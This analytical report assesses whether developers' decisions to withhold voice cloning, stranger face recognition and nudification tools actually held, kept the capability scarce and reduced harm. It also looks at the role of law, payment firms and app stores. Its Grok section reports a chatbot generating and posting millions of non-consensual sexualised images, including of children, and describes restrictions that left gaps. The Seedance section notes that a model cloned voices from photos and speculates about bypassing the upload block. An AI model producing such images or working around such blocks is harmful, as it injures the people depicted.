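ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had to act even faster. It opened its video model Seedance 2.0 for testing on a Saturday in February 2026. Two days later, Pan Tianhong, founder of the media company MediaStorm, showed that the model needed only a photograph of his face to produce speech in a voice very close to his own. According to TechNode, he hadn't supplied a recording. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model also recreated his office.

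A face doesn't contain enough information to reproduce a voice that closely. The most likely explanation is that ByteDance had trained the model on Pan's many public videos, and it had learned his face and voice together. If so, the model would also reproduce the voices of other people who appear in many videos, but would fail for most private individuals. Neither report includes a test on an unknown person.

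The same day, the platform stopped accepting realistic photographs and videos of people as references. ByteDance's apps began requiring users to record their own face and voice before creating an avatar of themselves. At the official launch that Thursday, Seedance still blocked direct uploads of celebrities' faces and asked people to verify their identity before generating videos of themselves.

ByteDance could make these changes within hours because it ran the model on its own servers. The changes restricted uploads, but the model may still connect famous faces with their voices. A user who supplied the face another way, such as through a detailed written description, might still get the voice. The company would have to test for this separately.

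The case also shows a weakness in reviewing features from a written list. The model could make a voice from a photograph even if nobody had proposed that feature. A reviewer could have caught this before launch only by giving the model pictures of well-known people and listening to the results.

### Google opens cloning to developers

Google made voice cloning widely available in September 2026, after first offering it to approved customers of its cloud division. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) announced the models. Alan Cowen, who co-wrote the announcement, had been chief executive of Hume AI when it deliberately left cloning out of its EVI 2 model. A company's decision to withhold a capability doesn't bind its staff once they work elsewhere.

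Developers can copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that they must also supply a recording of the voice's owner giving spoken consent, and that Google checks that both recordings are of the same person. Google adds an inaudible watermark to every clip and attaches a signed record of origin to clips in copied voices.

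Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* lists four ways to choose a voice: using a preset, picking from a library that now holds more than 2,000 voices, describing a voice in writing, and copying a voice. The library held 30 voices a year earlier, so a developer who only wants an unusual voice now has less reason to copy a real person's.

Google doesn't offer voice copying through AI Studio, its website for developers, in Illinois, Texas, the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or India. Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) notes that Google gives no reason for the exclusions, and that developers in France can still use the other three kinds of voice. Illinois and Texas both have laws on collecting voiceprints, so privacy law is a plausible explanation. The EU's transparency rules for AI had also begun to apply less than two months earlier, but nobody at Google has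 publicly linked them to the exclusions.

Google had not publicly promised to keep voice cloning from developers, so its launch matters here mainly as a sign of how normal the feature has become. Elon Musk's company xAI was already letting customers copy a voice from a clip of up to two minutes.

### What moved the developers

The reasons developers gave are only part of the story, and for some changes they gave none.

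| Change | Reason the developer gave | Possible reasons it didn't give |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI widens access to Custom Voices | Organisations want a brand voice | Rivals already sold cloning |
| Kyutai publishes a cloning model | None in the model's guide | Rivals' free models, or a wish for more users |
| Google opens cloning to developers | Creative work such as games and audiobooks | Rivals' services, or more trust in its consent check |
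| Google leaves out six places | None | Privacy law |
| Microsoft removes the VibeVoice code | Use outside the model's stated purpose | Fear of bad publicity |
| ByteDance blocks references to real people | Feedback from users | The viral video, or fear of regulators |

None of these developers cites competition as a reason. It surely had some influence, but it doesn't explain the timing well. When Kyutai first refused to release its encoder in July, it published likeness scores for several cloning models that anyone could already download. Since it held back despite those rivals, something else must have changed by January, even if only the number of rival models. OpenAI likewise held back for years while other companies sold voice cloning.

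The evidence for demand from business customers is better. OpenAI and Google both described their products by what companies would do with them. OpenAI's 2024 preview discussed patients and health workers alongside translated marketing videos, but by the end of 2025 the company was writing about customer support and brand avatars. Companies pay for speech in large quantities and patients don't, so a commercial product tends to shift towards business uses unless someone inside the developer protects the others. The change therefore doesn't show that the patients were a pretext. Business demand explains Kyutai's reversal less well, since the laboratory gives its models away.

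Better consent checks probably made the decision easier for OpenAI and Google, which now both match a spoken consent statement to the voice sample. But Microsoft was already verifying speakers' consent in 2021, before OpenAI had built Voice Engine, so the invention of the basic check can't explain the timing of the releases. Kyutai released its model without a consent check.

Public alarm, by contrast, pushed developers toward restraint. It is the clearest cause of ByteDance's restrictions and may have contributed to Microsoft's. ByteDance acted within three days of release and Microsoft within eleven, while the decisions to offer cloning took months or years. A company that waits for public alarm before restricting a tool will therefore act quickly, but only after the public has it.

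The law may be restricting voice cloning more than any of the developers' own policies. If privacy law is the reason for Google's six exclusions, a developer in Chicago can't get through AI Studio what a developer in New York can, even if Google's product team would prefer to offer it. Google could drop a voluntary limit at any time, but this one would last until the law changed or the company found a way to comply.

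### What the delays bought

OpenAI hoped that its preview would help end the use of voice passwords at banks, bring about policies to protect people's voices, inform the public better, and improve ways to trace where audio comes from. The company had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023.

There has been progress on most of these. Tennessee passed its law on voice copying, the EU now requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, and Google attaches a watermark and a record of origin. But we have no good way to tell how much of this OpenAI's delay caused, and people were working on all of it for other reasons. OpenAI could only warn banks about voice passwords, and more than a year after the preview, Altman complained that some financial institutions still accepted them.

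The delay also didn't keep cloned voices out of the 2024 American election. That January, while OpenAI was testing Voice Engine with partners, someone used another company's tool to imitate President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters. The second kind of restraint had already failed by then, but OpenAI's caution may still have helped, because a second tool, from a much better-known company, could have led to more such calls.

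The earlier calculation helps to explain when a delay is worth most. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full version of a cloning tool would produce 100 units of benefit and 300 of harm each year, and that people gradually get better alternatives. Without the tool, they could get 20% of the benefit and do 30% of the harm in the first year, 40% and 60% in the second, and 60% and 90% from the third year on.

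| Year | Benefit a release would add | Harm a release would add | Net value of a full release | Net value of a version with a strong check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 210 | −130 | +51 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | −60 | +42 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | +10 | +33 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | +10 | +33 |

The last column again assumes that the check keeps 90% of the benefit and lets through 10% of the harm. On these figures, withholding the full version for the first two years avoids a net loss of 190, and withholding it for two more forgoes a net gain of 20. A developer who holds back early and releases later may therefore have been right both times. Kyutai's reversal could be such a case, but nobody can judge that unless the laboratory explains what changed.

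But a developer with a strong check loses by waiting, even in the first year. Holding back the narrower version for two years would mean a loss of 93 units, borne mostly by people with a good reason to want a particular voice. If OpenAI could have built such a check in 2023, its long preview protected people only from a release without the check, which it didn't have to make, and kept a useful product from patients. Many of those patients could use ElevenLabs or Apple's Personal Voice instead, so the real loss was probably smaller than the table suggests.

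The strength of the consent check is an assumption that OpenAI and Google are best placed to test. They could report how many attempts their checks reject, how many confirmed cases of impersonation get through, and how many honest speakers fail. Those numbers would also help the next developer decide whether to wait or release something narrower.

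## Whether restraint has held in face recognition and sexual deepfakes

Most decisions to withhold voice cloning are only a few years old. Developers have been deciding whether to identify strangers from photographs since at least 2010, and whether to offer sexual images of real people since 2019, so there has been more time to see whether restraint held, in the same three senses as for voice cloning.

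### Google's refusal and Clearview's arrival

Face recognition also uses an encoder, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers that software can compare with other lists. The software needs only the owner's list to unlock a phone, but to identify a stranger it has to search a huge collection of lists linked to names for the closest match.

Searching a collection also produces more mistakes. If the software matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, it will hardly ever unlock a phone for the wrong person, but a search through ten million faces will produce about 100 false matches.

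In 2011 Google was one of the few companies that could have assembled such a collection. Marketplace's *"Too creepy for Google" barrier somehow met* (2011) reports that in May its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said Google could build a database for identifying people in the street but wouldn't, because the idea was too creepy even for Google. Later that month he told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes the remark and casts doubt on it. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that Google had earlier planned only to delay the technology until it had done more testing, as it feared that people would use it to track strangers.

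Google went on to build narrower face recognition features. By the end of 2011 its social network could suggest names for people in photographs, but only if those people had opted in. Google Photos later grouped the faces in a user's own albums. As far as outsiders can tell, the company has never offered the public a way to identify any stranger by their face.

Clearview AI, a small New York company that started in 2017, built roughly what Google had withheld. It copied photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, and let police search the collection by face. In January 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Clearview had more than three billion photographs and over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Other companies have since opened face-search websites to the public.

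Google kept to its decision not to offer face recognition that identifies strangers, but others offered it several years later. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because face recognition was much less accurate in 2011. But Google could have put the feature on every Android phone, whereas Clearview had to sell to police departments one at a time. Fewer people have probably been identified by strangers than if Google had released the feature, although nobody has measured this.

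Clearview's product has also done some good. Investigators have used it to identify children in abuse images, and Ukraine has used it to identify dead soldiers. But face recognition in general has led police to arrest the wrong people. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight such arrests in the United States.

The law narrowed Clearview's business more than Google's example did. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data, and civil liberties groups sued Clearview under it. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States. European regulators have repeatedly fined Clearview, including €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024, but have had trouble enforcing the fines because the company has no office in Europe.

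### Three companies limit sales to the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their face recognition business within a few days of each other. Researchers had already shown that some commercial face analysis software made far more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin.

| Company | Limit in June 2020 | What happened later |
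|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose face recognition | In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract for a UK Home Office system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Barred US police from using its face-comparison service for a year | In 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Refused to sell face recognition to US police until a national law regulated it | In 2024 it also barred them from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition |

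Amazon and Microsoft have not announced an end to their limits. IBM argued that its British contract was consistent with its promise, because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. The contract may fit the exact wording of IBM's 2020 letter, but many readers thought the letter meant IBM was leaving face recognition altogether. A developer that wants credit for restraint should describe what it is giving up in terms narrow enough for outsiders to check.

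These limits probably prevented little harm. Microsoft said at the time that it had not sold the technology to US police, and Amazon had few known police customers. Most departments bought from specialist suppliers, which kept selling it. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match by software that came from none of the three companies. In the earlier calculation's terms, r (the share of the harm that would happen anyway) was close to 1.

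The companies may have had more influence on politics than on policing, by making it harder to dismiss critics of the technology as cranks. But lawmakers had begun to act before the companies did. In 2019, for instance, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition.

### Facebook's deleted faces and Meta's glasses

Facebook had one of the best collections of named faces, because its users had spent a decade labelling friends in photographs. Its software used those labels to suggest names in new pictures. In November 2021 the company, which had just renamed itself Meta, shut the system down and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people.

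Meta cited public concern and unclear rules. It also had a financial reason, since a judge had approved a $650 million settlement under the Illinois law that February. Blind users lost a useful feature, because Facebook's automatic photo descriptions could no longer include the names of friends in the picture.

Meta kept the underlying software after the shutdown, and in 2024 it began testing face recognition against scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and as a way for people to recover locked accounts. Both uses are much narrower than naming everybody in a photograph, because they compare a face with pictures of one known person. Meta says it deletes the face data afterwards.

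In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased face-recognition feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses. Meta had added core parts of the feature as early as January, according to Horne (2026) in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. NameTag appeared to turn faces captured by the glasses into numbers and compare them with profiles stored on the wearer's phone. *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says that people had installed the app on more than fifty million phones, though the feature was dormant.

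Meta called the work "purely exploratory" and said it had made "no final decision". It removed the code a day after WIRED's report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). No launch had been reported by late September, but Meta can restore the code in an update.

Glasses that matched faces only against stored profiles would be a narrower use of face recognition than Clearview's. They could help someone who is blind or can't recognise faces to know which friend has just walked in. But the glasses have to measure every face in view to check whether it belongs to a friend. The wearer and the friend can agree to this, but the other passengers on a train can't. Amazon's Ring doorbells raise the same problem. In December 2025 they began recognising visitors the owner had labelled, except in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, which all restrict the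 use of face data.

Meta's refusal matters more than IBM's did because Meta has already sold the glasses and distributed the app. In 2024 two Harvard students showed that they could identify strangers using Meta's glasses and existing services, and they withheld their code. Few people will assemble such a system themselves, but the fifty million people who have Meta's app won't need to if Meta adds face recognition to it.

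### Microsoft drops emotion recognition

A developer may also withdraw a feature because it doesn't work as claimed. In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew software that was supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces, along with software that guessed attributes such as age and gender. New customers were cut off immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using it.

Microsoft said that experts don't agree on what an emotion is, and that conclusions drawn from faces may not hold across regions and groups of people. It was also worried about privacy and discrimination. A 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues had found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Software that detects scowls accurately can therefore still be poor at detecting anger.

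This weakens the usual argument that somebody else will build the feature. If the feature barely works, its benefit B is close to zero, so releasing it mostly adds harm, and few legitimate users lose much if it is withdrawn. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant for looking "unenthusiastic" hurts the applicant and learns nothing useful.

Microsoft still allowed emotion detection in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This narrower use seems sensible, because a description of someone's expression can be useful to a blind person even if nobody should base a hiring decision on it. Other companies went on selling emotion detection, so it didn't become scarce. An EU ban on its use in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

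Weak validity is a good reason to refuse a feature, but like high cost, it may stop applying as the technology improves. Face identification was also unreliable in 2010, when Google said it wanted more testing. It has since become accurate enough to be useful, which makes it more dangerous to people who don't want strangers to know who they are. A developer that also objects to the intrusion should therefore record that objection separately.

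### DeepNude and its copies

DeepNude was an early program for turning photographs of women into fake nudes. It became widely known in June 2019, when the technology site Motherboard reported on it. Its anonymous maker took it down within about a day, saying that too many people would misuse it and that "the world is not yet ready for DeepNude".

By then people had copies on their own computers, and modified versions soon appeared. The maker's restraint also lasted only a few weeks. In July he sold the software to an anonymous buyer for $30,000, according to the research company Deeptrace, which later became Sensity. In 2020 Sensity found that the Telegram bot that had mass-produced fake nudes used a version of the same software.

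The withdrawal therefore didn't last or keep the capability scarce, and it probably prevented little harm. The maker said he had not expected so many users, but the product's ordinary use was misuse, and anyone who asked what the women in the photographs would think could have predicted the result. If he had asked this before release and decided against it, others would probably have made something similar eventually, because the research behind it was public, but they would have had to do the work themselves.

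### Models of real people on Civitai

Open image generators made the problem larger, because people share versions adapted to depict one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 such models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022.

The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, hosted on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those targeted women. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

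These figures count models and downloads, so they don't show how many sexual images people made. Someone might download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't run the models to see what they would produce.

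Civitai restricted the pictures that people displayed on its pages, but did not clearly ban models that could make forbidden pictures elsewhere. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people in it. Among the Stable Diffusion variants, the researchers found 799 models of real people on Civitai and 11 on Hugging Face. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because the two sites attract different users. Hugging Face also still hosted almost 200 such models across both model families.

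Enforcement seems to work when a platform tries. Civitai banned photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none. The supply of other models was fairly concentrated. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux, a better base model, came out. Its release appears to have contributed to the jump even though older base models were free. Something else may also have contributed, but the timing is evidence against the claim that one more open image model can't add harm because others already exist.

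Civitai had heard objections to models of real people for years. In May 2025, only days after it lost card payments because its processor withdrew, it banned all models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones. Civitai said that potential new payment partners required the change, and it also pointed to new laws.

The ban also removed models of people who might have agreed to them and models for harmless satire. By July 2025, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to another large repository, according to the news site 404 Media. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban therefore probably made many models harder to find, although nobody can count the copies on people's own computers.

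### Grok

Until late 2025, the large AI companies mostly tried to stop their image tools from undressing real people. xAI took a different approach with Grok, the chatbot it built into the social network X. It added a "spicy mode" in August 2025 and opened image editing to all users in December (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*; TechSpot).

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both services, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users asked the chatbot to alter photographs of women and children, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many.

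#### How many of the images were sexual

Three groups estimated the share of sexual or revealing images, with different methods.

| Who estimated | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models with some human checks | At least 41% sexualised women, or about 1.8 million images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images | 65% sexualised men, women or children, or about 3 million images |
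| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The last row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included swimwear and images of men. All three groups judged images by appearance and could not tell whether the person shown had consented or was real. The number of non-consensual images is lower than these totals, but clearly still very large.

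The same group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, and from these it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group classified the images by appearance, not by any country's law, though some news reports describe all of them as illegal child abuse material.

Grok seems to have added considerable harm, even though nudifiers were already available elsewhere. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted far more sexualised images in a week. Most of the people who made these images with Grok had probably never looked for a nudifier. They used Grok because it was already in front of them, free, and part of a joke that others were sharing.

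#### One restriction after another

The first public response was a post from Grok's account admitting to "lapses in safeguards," quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). A chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post was weak evidence of what the company intended. X's spokesperson said that users who asked for illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

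On 8 January X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. The number of images then fell significantly, Conger and colleagues report. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change merely made the abuse profitable. Both can be true, and charging for a harmful feature gives the company a reason to keep it.

The following week X said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothes for any user. The account then largely refused requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limit also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, had found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

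In June, International Business Times UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) that an investigation had still found such deepfakes. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened its protections, closes offenders' accounts and reports them to the police.

Grok might have been easier to control if somebody had reviewed the new feature before launch. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that X published three annual risk reports on its service without assessing Grok, and in one of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people.

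#### Where the cases stand

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in mid-October. Ofcom has dropped the questions about children's access to pornography for now to concentrate on illegal content. It could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to make payment companies withdraw their services from X. But according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it can't investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that.

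Vergnolle reports that the European Commission's investigation was also unresolved on 3 December. She asks whether Europe needs its new ban on nudifiers when it hasn't finished enforcing the law it already had. Her complaint about speed is fair, but the new ban covers the tool itself, whatever the size of the company behind it, while the older law mainly governs how very large platforms handle risks on their services.

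Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the return of any illegal profits. The states say the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and then misled the public about fixing the problem. They also allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. California's attorney general announced an investigation in January.

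### When one company's refusal mattered

The three kinds of restraint came apart in almost every case.

| Decision | Did the developer keep to it? | Did the capability stay scarce? | Was there less harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google withholds face search (2011) | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell | For several years | Probably |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit sales (2020) | Amazon and Microsoft yes, IBM arguably | No | Probably little |
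| Facebook stops naming faces (2021) | Yes for that product | No | Probably some |
| Microsoft drops emotion recognition (2022) | Yes, with an exception for blind people | No | Probably some |
| DeepNude's maker withdraws it (2019) | No | No | Little, if any |
| Civitai bans models of real people (2025) | It removed them from public listings | Partly | Probably some |
| X restricts Grok (2026) | Only partly, if the states are right | No | Yes on X, but less clearly elsewhere |

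A refusal did the most good when the company could have reached many people who would not have looked for the tool. Google had that reach through its phones, Meta has it through its glasses, and X had it through a chatbot in its users' feeds. IBM's withdrawal mattered less because the police already had other suppliers. A small speech company is closer to IBM's position unless its product is unusually good or easy to use.

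Smaller firms filled the gap in both fields, but at very different speeds. Clearview needed years to collect billions of photographs and find customers, and its company name, database and contracts then gave courts something to act against. DeepNude's imitators needed days and could stay anonymous. Refusing early is therefore more valuable when a rival would need something scarce, such as a collection of named faces. For sexual deepfakes, the scarce thing is a large audience, which a company like X can supply.

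The law worked best where it let ordinary people sue. The Illinois statute was passed in 2008, before any of these decisions, yet it helped to end Facebook's system and narrowed Clearview's market nationwide. Regulators with larger powers have investigated Grok for most of a year without reaching a decision. They have to give the company a fair hearing, but a fine two years later does little for the victims of an image that spreads in an hour. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. This helps sooner, but only once somebody has found the image.

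Laws aimed at large platforms also miss many of the worst sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to sexual deepfakes. These counts overstate how many members have fake images online now, because they include old search results and pages that only advertise a nudifier next to a politician's name. The researchers found images still online for eight members, all women. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside Europe. The researchers want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to be legally required to check whom they serve.

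Payment companies can act within days, as they did with Civitai. They can also be arbitrary. In July 2025 two online game stores removed or hid many lawful adult games under pressure from payment companies, and the developers had no court to appeal to. Payment companies have no power over software that people share for free, and they may be more reluctant to give up a large customer. None is publicly known to have cut off X over Grok.

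App stores also have power that they are reluctant to use. In 2020 Apple disabled Clearview's iPhone app for breaking its distribution rules. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple also threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualised deepfakes. The private threat may have pushed Grok's developer to tighten its safeguards, but outsiders can't see what Apple asked for or whether it checked the result. Removing an app would also leave its website running, though a nudifier that people have to look for will tempt fewer teenagers than one already on their phones.
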